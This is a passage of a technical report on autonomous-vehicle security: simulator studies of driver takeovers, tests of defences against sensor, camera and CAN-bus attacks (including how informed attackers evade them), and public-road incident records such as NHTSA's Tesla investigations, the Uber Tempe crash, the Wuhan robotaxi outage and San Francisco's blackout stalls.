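Payre and colleagues also found that, after the ransom demand, the steering angle varied about three times as much among drivers who took control as in cars still on automation. They interpret this as worse control, but because the comparison is between people and software, it doesn't show that the ransom demand made people steer worse than they normally would.

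### Attention while the car drives itself

Ban and Jeon tested participants' awareness by pausing the simulation without warning and asking about the road. Participants without a second task scored 84 out of 100 on average, compared with 29 for those who were typing and 30 for those who were also playing the word game. Drivers are allowed to be this inattentive in a Level 4 car, but in a Level 2 car they would have largely stopped supervising.

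Even drivers with no other task can differ in how actively they supervise the automation. In another experiment in the National Science Foundation's repository, researchers assigned 48 drivers to use the automation actively or passively and then staged near misses. The passive group braked harder and less consistently. Despite a reliable warning, drivers also failed to slow down for a car running a red light when something blocked their view of it. This is a problem for any defence that relies on drivers to act on warnings about dangers they can't yet see.

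Drivers seem to become more attentive after experiencing automation failures. Ban and Jeon describe a 2019 experiment by Louw and others in which the automation repeatedly failed without requesting a takeover. The first time, drivers looked mainly at the instrument panel and were slow to return their attention to the road. After several failures, they looked more at the parts of the road that mattered. On a real road, the first automation failure a driver experiences may also be the only one, so averages over repeated failures can overstate how attentive drivers would be.

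These experiments do not test boredom over long periods. Participants waited 30 to 60 seconds for a takeover request in Liang and colleagues' experiment, about two minutes for an alert in Ban and Jeon's, and 4 or 10 minutes for a failure in Payre and colleagues'. Aliebrahimi staged an attack in every four-minute drive, or 15 an hour. In the timing analysis's example, the automation makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, a rate 15,000 times lower. Someone who has used the same car for months without a problem will probably be less alert than any of these participants.

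### People compared with the modelled driver

A driver can fail to notice a problem, notice it but decide not to intervene, or intervene badly. The chance of a successful rescue is therefore

$$P(\text{rescue}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{intervene} \mid \text{notice}) \times P(\text{succeed} \mid \text{intervene})$$

where "notice" means seeing that the car needs correcting, whatever the cause. For the modelled driver, the second factor is 1.

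| Stage | Modelled driver | People in simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Detects every cue on a fixed list, and nothing else | Could identify the attack afterwards in 72 of 80 cases (Aliebrahimi) |
| Deciding | Always intervenes | Took over in 9 of 33 cases after a ransom demand (Payre and colleagues), stopped in 37 of 80 under attack (Aliebrahimi) |
| First action | After 2.5 seconds in the standard runs | After 3.8 to 4.6 seconds on average with an alarm (Ban and Jeon) |
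| Controlling the car | Follows fixed rules | One crash in 15 takeovers (Payre and colleagues), harder braking in dense traffic (Liang and colleagues) |

Real drivers differ most from the modelled driver in how they decide whether to intervene. Varying the modelled driver's reaction time from 1 to 3.5 seconds does not account for someone who sees the problem but trusts the car to handle it.

The assumption that drivers always act is more realistic when the car moves unexpectedly. When Parker and colleagues made the car change lanes, 25 of the 32 drivers made large steering movements. But these drivers were already driving by hand, so a Level 2 driver with hands off the wheel might respond later.

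None of these experiments exposed people to the distance and steering errors from the openpilot simulations. An experiment could compare people directly with the modelled driver by giving them control of the wheel and pedals in the same simulated runs.

### Small samples and no real danger

| Experiment | Participants | Age | Role in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payre and colleagues | 37 | Average 36 | Level 3 driver |
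| Aliebrahimi | 20 | 21 to 48 | Level 2 driver |
| Parker and colleagues | 32 | 18 to 26 | Driver without automation |
| Ban and Jeon | 45 | 20 to 35 | Level 4 occupant |
| Alam and colleagues | 50 | Mostly 21 to 30 | Robotaxi passenger |
| Liang and colleagues | 57 | 18 to 72 | Level 3 driver |

Small samples give imprecise estimates. For example, 13 of 20 people stopped for the flashing light, which is compatible with a true rate between about 41% and 85%.

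Nobody in a simulator can get hurt, and it is hard to say which way this affects the results. Some of Aliebrahimi's participants may have left the automation on out of curiosity when they would have braked on a real road. But fear on a real road could also make people freeze or steer too far. Payre and colleagues acknowledge that their participants might have behaved differently in a real car.

People in a simulator are probably more attentive than they would be on the road because they expect something to go wrong. Aliebrahimi hid the purpose of her experiment, but participants had reason to suspect trouble by the third or fourth drive. Because she randomised the order, the analysis could be limited to each person's first drive, but that would leave about five people for each attack.

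The young samples may not be representative either, though older drivers don't necessarily do worse in every respect. Another study in the National Science Foundation's repository compared 24 younger and 24 older adults. The older group paid more attention to the road and less to the second task.

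## Tests of attack detection and automatic mitigation

Many drivers in the simulator experiments noticed an attack and still left the automation on, so carmakers have good reason to make the car detect and contain errors by itself. The value of such a defence depends on how many attacks it catches, how often it raises a false alarm and how long it takes. Accuracy and speed conflict, because a car that waits for more evidence makes fewer mistakes but has less time to brake.

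### Camera models that resist patches

PatchCleanser protects an image classifier against adversarial patches by covering parts of the image with blank squares. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied it to traffic signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, using a grid of 36 overlapping squares arranged so that at least one completely hides any patch covering up to 2.4% of the image. The model classifies the sign once under each square. If all 36 labels agree, the software accepts that label. Otherwise, it adds a second square to each image that produced a minority label, and accepts the minority label only if it stays the same wherever the second square is placed.

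Suppose a patch makes the model read a 100 km/h sign as 120. The model reads 100 when a square hides the patch. If the first square leaves the patch visible and the model reads 120, that answer will change when a second square hides the patch. If the first square hides the patch, the answer stays at 100 wherever the second square goes, provided that the model can read this sign with any two squares over it. Engineers can check this on a clean image by trying all 666 combinations of one or two squares. If every answer is right, no patch of that size can change the result, whatever its pattern or position. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass this check.

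Certified accuracy was only 1.7 to 4.8% with ordinary classifiers. A square over the centre of a sign often hides the digits, and without them a 30 looks like an 80. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the models on images with two squares on them, often near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for a small network and 60.0% for a larger one. When the researchers added real adversarial patches, the larger network classified 85.7% of the signs correctly. The ordinary version classified 74.6% correctly with the same squares and 76.6% without them, so masking without the new training slightly reduced accuracy.

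The protection raised the larger network's error rate on unaltered signs from 0.8%, with ordinary training and no defence, to 6.3%, with the new training and the squares. The network also has to run at least 36 times per image, and up to 666 times if its answers disagree. At an assumed one millisecond per run, that takes between 0.04 and 0.67 seconds. The test used 2,000 images and only digital patches, so it does not show how well the method works against a printed sticker in the rain.

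The certificate also requires a clean image and the correct answer, but a car on the road may see only the patched sign. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking method with guaranteed recovery for images that already contain a patch.

Finding a pedestrian is harder than reading a sign because the model must also locate the person. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on images of people, using average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed people and false detections. Adversarial patches reduced the undefended models' average score to about 31. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 77, and PAD raised it to 76.

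PAD needs about 30 seconds to process an image, and a car at 50 mph travels about 670 metres in that time. In tests with printed patches, it also tended to mistake people for patches and erase them, which is the error the attacker wants. Two certified defences scored about 69 on one detector with a single patch, while NutNet scored 87. A defence with a guarantee against every patch of a given size can therefore perform worse than one without it against the patches that people actually use.

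### Comparing one sensor with another

If an attack gets past the perception model, a second source of information may expose it. The *SLAMSpoof* attacks described earlier shift the position that a vehicle calculates from its lidar. *D-SLAMSpoof* proposes a defence, ISD-SLAM, that compares this position with measurements from inertial sensors, which record the vehicle's acceleration and rotation. A laser beside the road cannot alter those. The software combines the disagreement in direction and in speed into one number and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold:

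$$D = w_1 E_{\text{direction}} + w_2 E_{\text{speed}}$$

In simulations on two test courses, the detector missed 3% of what it should have caught (a recall of 0.97), and 4% of its alarms were false (a precision of 0.96). The researchers do not report how long detection took. Precision depends on how common attacks are, so on ordinary roads, where attacks are rare, most of the detector's alarms could be false.

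After an alarm, the vehicle stops using the lidar position and estimates its movement from the inertial sensors alone. When the attack ends, it restarts the lidar software from the estimated position. But this estimate drifts. A one-degree error in the estimated direction puts the position off by about 1.7 metres after 100 metres of driving. With that error, a car with 0.9 metres to spare on each side would reach the edge of its lane after about 52 metres, or 2.3 seconds at 50 mph, unless something else kept it in the lane.

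Comparing sensors also fails when an attacker makes them agree, as in the camera and lidar attack that Gupta and Passerone describe. The comparison is safest when the second sensor measures something the attacker cannot manipulate with the same equipment.

### Checks against physics

Software can also test whether one sensor's readings are physically possible. Pulse fingerprinting does not help against mirror attacks, which make a phantom object appear behind the mirror, because the lidar receives its own laser pulses.

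*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) removes such phantoms with a filter based on the geometry of reflection. Every line from the lidar to the phantom passes through the mirror's outline, and the mirror is opaque, so the lidar cannot be detecting a real object there. The phantom is also dim, because each pulse loses energy at the mirror on the way out and on the way back. If the mirror reflects half of the light each time, only a quarter remains.

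The filter first searches for large, flat, upright surfaces that could be mirrors. It holds back the points in the direction of these surfaces, about 5% of a scan, until it has detected a suspect object in several scans. The other points go straight to the driving software.

In tests on nine recordings of a real car approaching a mirror at about 8 km/h, the filter removed 96.31% of the phantoms' points, and 98.30% of the points it removed belonged to phantoms. Processing took 59 milliseconds per scan on average. Two older defences, both designed to detect laser spoofing, missed all 191 phantoms.

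In simulated drives, the open-source driving software Autoware stopped for the phantom in all 20 runs without the filter and in none of the 20 with it. In further drives with a second car following, that car hit the stopped vehicle in all five runs without the filter and in none of the five with it.

Holding back suspect points also delays the detection of real objects. In these simulations, suspect points reached the driving software after 0.73 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. In 0.73 seconds, a car travels 6.1 metres at 30 km/h and about 16 metres at 50 mph. The filter also needs at least four scans to confirm a phantom. At 35 km/h, it missed 2 of 10 phantoms because those two were each visible in only three scans.

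Bouferroum and colleagues report no removals in 27 simulated drives without an attack. The drives contain only 4,844 scans, or about eight minutes at ten scans a second, so the result is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 22 an hour.

Other physical checks use the car's own motion. If the brakes engage but the measured speed stays constant, either the brakes or the speed measurement must be faulty. *SoK* lists a 2018 detector for robotic vehicles that uses this kind of reasoning, and later ones such as SAVIOR (2020).

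### Guarding the CAN bus

Even if the perception software is right, an intruder can falsify a command on its way to the brakes. Classical CAN does not let a control unit check who sent a message. A message authentication code can add this check. The sender and receiver share a secret key, which the sender uses to calculate a short code from the message and a counter. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. The counter lets the receiver reject a valid command that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

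A classical CAN message holds only eight bytes of data, so the code has to be short. A three-byte code has $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) possible values, so a single random guess is very unlikely to succeed. The receiver checks the code before it acts, so it does not have to wait for suspicious behaviour to accumulate.

The code does not protect against an intruder who controls a unit that holds the key. For instance, the researchers who steered a Tesla from its Autopilot computer sent their commands from a legitimate source. A central gateway can limit how far an intruder gets before reaching such a unit. In the design that Yousseef and colleagues describe, applications cannot access the in-vehicle networks directly, and the gateway checks that messages follow the networks' rules.

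An intrusion detector looks for unusual messages, including ones from legitimate units. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, trained five detectors on traffic from a real vehicle running on a test bench. The data contained about 1.5 million harmless messages and 49,663 malicious ones, such as false speed and engine-temperature readings. All five detectors did well on ordinary attacks. They judged each message using only its own eight data bytes, so they did not need to wait for a second message.

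A car sends so many messages that a detector judging each one separately can raise many false alarms even if it rarely makes a mistake. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would have raised about 150 false alarms in this test, and the whole dataset covers only a little over 3.5 hours of traffic. At that rate of messages, keeping false alarms to one per 1,000 hours would require an error rate of at most about one in 400 million harmless messages. A practical system would need to combine many weak signs before it acted.

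### Signed updates and limits on commands

Signed updates prevent an attacker from replacing a car's software without the maker's approval. The maker uses a private key to calculate a signature from the update file, and the car checks it with the matching public key. Changing even one bit of the file makes the signature invalid. The car should also refuse older versions, because an old update with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

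An attacker might steal the private key or make the car skip the check, for example with the electromagnetic pulse described in the threat analysis. The signature also shows only who approved the file. A driving model with a planted trigger would pass the check if the maker signed it without finding the trigger, and so would an update with an ordinary programming error.

Limits on commands are the last check before the car moves, and they work even if nothing has detected the attack. In the openpilot simulations, however, the most effective attacks stayed within the limits and still caused crashes. A limit may also rely on data that an attacker can falsify. A car travelling at speed $v$ in a bend of radius $r$ has a sideways acceleration of

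$$a = \frac{v^2}{r}$$

To keep $a$ below 3 m/s², the software must allow only wide bends at high speed. If an attacker makes a car's speed reading show 25 mph when it is doing 50 mph, the software allows a bend four times as tight. At the car's true speed, that bend would require a sideways acceleration of up to 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can generally hold. A separate speed sensor for this check would remove that weakness.

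### Adding up small errors

A single odd reading is weak evidence of an attack, but a long run of them is stronger. A cumulative-sum detector, the kind that activated the recovery controller in the openpilot simulations, adds each new error $e$ to a running total $S$ and subtracts a fixed allowance $b$ for ordinary disagreement:

$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\; S + e - b)$$

The detector raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a threshold. $S$ cannot fall below zero, so years of good readings before an attack do not offset the bad readings during it.

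Suppose a car compares radar and camera measurements of the distance to a truck ten times a second. In normal driving, the two agree exactly in 90% of checks and differ by 2 metres in the other 10%. The allowance $b$ is 1 metre, so a 2-metre difference raises $S$ by 1, and an exact match lowers it by 1 unless it is already zero.

If an attacker makes the radar distance wrong by 3 metres, $S$ rises from zero to 2, 4 and then 6. With a threshold of 5, the alarm sounds at the third check, after 0.3 seconds. An error of 1.2 metres raises $S$ by only 0.2 per check, so the alarm takes 2.6 seconds.

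| Threshold | Delay with a 3-metre error | Delay with a 1.2-metre error | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 s | 1.6 s | 15 minutes |
| 5 | 0.3 s | 2.6 s | 21 hours |
| 7 | 0.4 s | 3.6 s | 1,700 hours |
| 9 | 0.5 s | 4.6 s | 136,000 hours |

Raising the threshold by 2 adds a tenth of a second to the delay for the large error and one second for the small one. It also makes false alarms about 81 times rarer. Good readings are nine times as common as bad ones, so each of the two extra steps the total has to climb makes a false alarm about nine times rarer.

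These intervals are optimistic because they depend on bad readings occurring independently, and rain or spray can cause many in a row. Even if bad readings stayed independent, doubling their share from 10% to 20% would cut the average interval at a threshold of 7 from 1,700 hours to about four hours.

A persistent error smaller than $b$ never triggers the alarm. If the distance is always wrong by 0.9 metres, each check gives

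$$S = \max(0,\; 0 + 0.9 - 1) = 0$$

and the total stays at zero for as long as the attack lasts. A mistake of 0.9 metres in the distance to a truck is usually harmless. The same error in the car's sideways position would put it at the edge of its lane, so a detector for lane position needs a much smaller allowance. But $b$ has to stay above the average error in normal driving, which is 0.2 metres in this example, or the total will climb without any attack.

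A detector that compares sideways speeds instead of positions can miss a slow drift. If it allows a difference of 0.5 m/s, an attacker could push the car sideways at 0.4 m/s, and the car would reach the lane edge after 2.25 seconds without an alarm. ISD-SLAM also compares direction and speed, so it might miss a slow enough drift too, although nobody seems to have tested this.

### False alarms across a fleet

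One false alarm per 1,000 driving hours would hardly bother a private owner, who might experience it once in several years. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis that each drive 15 hours a day covers 60,000 hours daily:

$$\frac{4{,}000 \times 15}{1{,}000} = 60 \text{ false alarms a day}$$

If each alarm made a car block a lane for five minutes, the fleet would block lanes for a total of five hours a day. If a real attack happened once a month, staff would see about 1,800 false alarms for every real one. They would probably come to treat the alarm as a nuisance, much as drivers do with a warning that sounds for no reason.

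At the table's threshold of 5, the same fleet would have about 2,900 false alarms a day, compared with 36 at a threshold of 7. A threshold of 9 would reduce this to about one every two days, but a small error would take 4.6 seconds to detect.

To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once per 1,000 hours, an operator would need about 3,000 hours of driving without one. A large fleet could log that much driving in an hour by running the detector silently, without letting it control the cars, but a university group with one test car could not do so in a reasonable time.

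### What the car does after an alarm

A car can respond to an alarm in several ways, and most of them do not require a person.

| Response | What it requires | Does it need a human? | Possible with nobody aboard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the suspect sensor | Another source of the same information | No | Yes |
| Switch to a backup controller | Trustworthy data for the backup | No | Yes |
| Slow down | Working brakes | No | Yes |
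| Ask the driver to take over | A driver who is ready, and working controls | Yes | No |
| Stop in the lane | Working brakes and enough steering to stay in the lane | No | Yes |
| Reach the shoulder | Brakes, steering, a free shoulder and a correct view beside the car | No | Yes |

Ignoring a sensor after a false alarm causes little disruption if the other sensors can do its job. MirrorGuard discards only the suspect points. But an attacker who can trigger the automatic response may be able to switch off a working sensor.

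A backup controller needs its own reliable information, or it will repeat the original error. It also has to drive competently. The learned controller that Chen and colleagues tested on openpilot prevented most forward collisions caused by false distances but often let the car drift out of its lane.

Slowing down helps even when the car has not identified which sensor is wrong. At openpilot's braking limit, a car needs about 71 metres to stop from 50 mph but only 26 from 30 mph. Slowing down needlessly is also less dangerous than stopping needlessly, although sudden slowing can still surprise the driver behind.

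A system's request for help is useful only if someone can respond in time. In a Level 2 or Level 3 car, the driver must respond, and is subject to the delays seen in the simulator experiments. A robotaxi can call a remote assistant, but it must do something safe while it waits.

Stopping in the lane is simple and leaves the car in a stable state, but it can cause the kind of crash that the defence is meant to prevent. In the undefended MirrorGuard simulations, the phantom made the car halt for a median of only 0.88 seconds. The simulated driver of the car behind reacted after 1.75 seconds and hit the halted car every time. A false alarm that caused similar braking would probably have the same result. Pulling onto the shoulder gets the car out of traffic, but only if its sensors are still reliable enough to steer there.

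A designer could match the car's response to the strength of the evidence of an attack. The car might ignore a suspect sensor or slow down once the evidence passes a low threshold, and stop only once it passes a high one. It would then respond early to small errors without stopping for every false alarm. An operator could use the same approach in a robotaxi, since none of these steps depends on a driver.

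### Attackers who know the defence

A test with old attacks shows whether a defence recognises those attacks, but once a carmaker installs the defence, an attacker can buy the car, study the defence and look for a weakness. An attacker who knows that the car uses a cumulative-sum detector, for example, would keep the error just below the detector's allowance. The attacker could also add one short burst of larger errors that brings the sum close to the threshold without reaching it.

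This strategy has a limit that engineers can calculate. If $S$ starts at zero and no alarm sounds during $n$ checks with threshold $h$, the errors satisfy

$$e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n \le nb + h$$

With $b = 1$, $h = 7$ and 20 checks over two seconds, undetected errors can total at most 27 metres, an average of 1.35 metres per check. The car is safe from an undetected attack of this kind if it can tolerate such errors. The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot also falsify the measurement used for comparison.

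Informed attackers have reversed some of the best results of learned detectors. Hossain and Moriano let an attacker who knew the detector change each data byte, which ranges from 0 to 255, by at most 1 or 5. All five detectors that had previously performed well missed significantly more attacks as a result. The attacker was less successful at causing false alarms. One detector, based on a large set of randomised decision trees, resisted the attack better than the others. However, the researchers had calculated the changes for a neural network and reused them on the tree-based models, so an attack designed for the trees might work better. They also do not claim that a changed message would always keep its harmful effect on the car.

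Attackers may not need full knowledge of a detector to evade it. Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* that fully informed attackers reduced detector performance by up to 60%. Attackers who had to practise on a substitute model trained on separate data still reduced it by up to 43%, although some of their attempts made the malicious messages easier to detect.

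Camera defences show the same pattern. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, SAC raised the average precision of attacked models from about 31 to 61, but an attacker who knew how it worked could easily bypass it. NutNet had the best overall score against ordinary patches, while DIFFender scored only 56, but NutNet was more vulnerable to informed attacks. DIFFender includes random steps that make it harder for an attacker to calculate an effective patch. PAD was largely unaffected by informed attacks, but it needs half a minute per image. Similarly, the 2023 defence for shared perception described in the threat analysis caught most of the original attacks but few of the later, smaller shifts.

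MirrorGuard did better in this kind of test. Bouferroum and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew every setting and made the phantom about twice as bright, so that it looked less like a reflection. The filter removed 89.30% of the phantom's points in the real recordings, down from 96.31%, and the simulated car still did not stop in any of ten drives. For much brighter phantoms, the researchers recommend switching off the brightness test; the filter can still remove about 89% of the points without it.

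The researchers also placed phantoms next to real objects to see whether the filter would erase the real ones. It removed at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's points and 1.2% of a car's. These results are encouraging, but the attacker was limited to one flat, stationary mirror. The tests did not cover curved or moving mirrors, which an attacker who has read the paper would have an obvious reason to try.

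Within their stated limits, certified defences remove the need to guess what an attacker will try. Saxena and colleagues measured 85.7% accuracy against patches designed against the unprotected model, but the certified accuracy is 60.0% for any patch of the permitted size, including one designed by someone who knows the defence. A carmaker that expects informed attackers should plan for accuracy as low as 60%, and lower if the patch covers more than 2.4% of the image.

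## Records from public roads, with and without a driver

Police, regulators and operators have recorded hundreds of cases of automation going wrong on public roads. These records show what follows an error in real traffic, where nobody is expecting an experiment and, in a robotaxi, nobody can take the wheel. Most of the cases seem to be faults or ordinary model errors rather than attacks, so the records don't measure how often attacks happen or succeed.

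### Hazards in plain view

Autopilot is Tesla's older Level 2 system, which combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. In 2016, a Model S on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer on a clear day, killing the car's driver. NHTSA estimated that the driver could have seen the trailer for at least seven seconds before the crash. The driver neither braked nor steered, and the car's emergency braking system gave no warning and did not brake. The driver's last recorded action, less than two minutes before the crash, was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph.

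NHTSA began a wider investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes at emergency scenes, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. It then reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the 211, the agency had enough data to measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

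| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

NHTSA was also able to determine what the driver did in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. In 78%, the driver steered less than a second before the crash or not at all.

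These drivers may have had less time than the table suggests, because a hazard can be visible well before there is any sign that the car has failed to detect it. The timing analysis showed this for a stationary truck. With the same braking rates and a 2.5-second reaction time, a driver at 65 mph who waits for that sign hits the truck at about 29 mph, even if the truck had been visible for ten seconds.

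But that driver would have been braking for about 2.3 seconds before the impact. Most of the drivers in NHTSA's data braked much later or not at all, so misplaced trust in a car they were watching closely is unlikely to explain many of these crashes, and inattention fits better. Fortune (2022), covering an earlier phase of the investigation, reported that many drivers did have their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late to help.

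All of these figures come from crashes. The 135 do not include drivers who noticed the hazard and braked in time, so the 82% does not show how often drivers in general fail.

### Overriding by accident

In another 111 crashes, the driver seems to have overridden Autopilot without meaning to. Turning the steering wheel hard enough switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. Of the 55 crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

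NHTSA partly blames Autopilot's design. The system resisted small steering corrections and switched its steering off if the driver pushed harder. The competing systems that the agency tested paused lane centering when the driver steered and resumed it automatically afterwards, so a driver who nudged the wheel by accident got the steering assistance back.

The forged override described in the timing analysis, a false steering-torque signal, could leave a car in the same state, with its speed held and no one steering.

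### The recall and its aftermath

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars, conceding that Autopilot's controls might not be enough for a system that needs constant supervision. It issued a software update that, according to Digital Trends, made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks, and let the car suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had it were still crashing.

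A crash on 13 October 2026 may have been similar. A Tesla drove past cones and flares into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, switched on. Investigators had not confirmed this when Digital Trends reported it.

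Tesla has since changed its driver monitoring again. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the monitoring now works more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses. It is also less strict in the faster driving profiles, where the car travels farther during any lapse of attention.

### The test driver in Tempe

Professional supervisors can stop paying attention too. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise it.

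The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash. The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber was concerned about false alarms, it had programmed the software to delay emergency action for one second, which left 0.2 seconds. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its test system was driving. The supervisor had been looking at her phone. She looked up about a second before the crash but did not brake until after it.

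The one-second delay was the same kind of compromise as the detection thresholds in the defence tests. It made needless braking rarer but used up most of the remaining time. The delay might have been tolerable with an attentive supervisor, who would have had several seconds to act. Uber's design depended on that supervisor and had no independent safeguard when she looked away.

### When the camera and the driver both see badly

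Supervision is harder in poor visibility, because fog, dust or low sun can blind the cameras and the driver at the same time. NHTSA has been investigating FSD crashes in such conditions since October 2024. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

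FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. The agency found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

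Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that the crash count is too low, because limits in Tesla's data labelling prevented a consistent search for similar crashes.

On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla further questions, with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility, how much later it alerts the driver, and when it disengages. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking at the road could easily miss a silent yellow message. Digital Trends' timeline, which continues past the Fairfield crash, lists no outcome of the inquiry.

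A separate NHTSA inquiry into FSD's traffic violations covers errors that leave the driver much less time to react than the typical Autopilot crash. NHTSA writes that in some reported incidents, FSD changed into an oncoming lane with little notice to the driver or chance to intervene. Even an attentive driver may react too late then, as with the sudden steering errors in the openpilot simulations.

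### Braking for nothing

In phantom braking, the car slows sharply for an obstacle that isn't there. NHTSA investigated this in 695,000 Teslas and closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, or nearly four for every 100 cars. A car at highway speed typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road.

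Drivers can cancel this error by pressing the accelerator, and they usually did. The cars did not stop or leave their lanes, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

But a driver can cancel the braking only after it has started, and a following vehicle could hit the car before the driver reacts. Suppose the car loses 15 mph in two seconds and then holds the lower speed. If the driver behind takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², the gap between the vehicles shrinks by about 15 metres. In the worst typical case, a loss of 20 mph in one second, it shrinks by about 26 metres. At 70 mph, a vehicle covers those distances in about 0.5 and 0.8 seconds.

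Most drivers leave a longer gap than that, but some don't. The lack of collisions is probably due partly to Tesla drivers cancelling the braking quickly, and perhaps partly to incomplete reports. In the MirrorGuard simulations, by contrast, the following car hit the vehicle in front every time because that vehicle stopped completely.

Sudden braking can also hurt the people in the car. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes US workplace-safety data, obtained by TechCrunch, on dozens of injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2025. The injuries included sprains and whiplash from sudden stops, often for debris that did not exist. Crash counts may omit such injuries because the car hit nothing.

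NHTSA closed the Tesla inquiry without a recall, citing a low demonstrated hazard and a steep fall in reports, to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. It added that closing the inquiry did not rule out a defect.

### A fleet stops in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic across Wuhan, China. The city's traffic police said in an official report that the problem began at 20:57, that cars halted on main roads and elevated expressways, and that a system malfunction seemed to be the cause, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). They reported no injuries. A traffic officer said in a video published by the news outlet The Paper that at least 100 cars were involved, Reuters (2026) reported on 1 April.

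The doors could still open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. In a second-hand account by info.sk, one woman's car displayed a message saying that the driving system had failed and staff would come. Nobody came, so she pressed the SOS button and was again told to expect help. She eventually got out by herself. Gioino (2026), in Fortune China, puts the longest wait at two hours. Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions online videos in which other vehicles had run into the back of stopped taxis.

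Baidu had not formally explained the failure by 3 April, and the police were still investigating (Cheng, 2026, *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan*). EVMagz reports that customer-service staff blamed network problems, but this is unconfirmed.

A hundred cars breaking down in one evening almost certainly means that something they shared had failed, such as a server, a network connection or an update. If the cars in a fleet of 500 each broke down independently once in 1,000 hours, the city would see one breakdown every two hours. An attacker who gained control of a shared part might be able to cause the same stoppage, though these accounts contain no sign that one did.

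Chinese authorities then suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). A car stopped in the fast lane may technically have reached a minimal risk condition, but its passengers and the traffic behind it were clearly still in danger.

### A blackout in San Francisco

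On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some blocked the road while they waited for an answer.

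San Francisco held a hearing in March 2026 on the robotaxis that stalled during the December power outage. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to The Voice of San Francisco, which traces the figure to data Waymo submitted to the state regulator. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* rounds this to nearly 1,600. Just over 800 cars entered the affected area, an average of about two long stops per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars.

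People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA also reports that at least three cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others hindered firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation.

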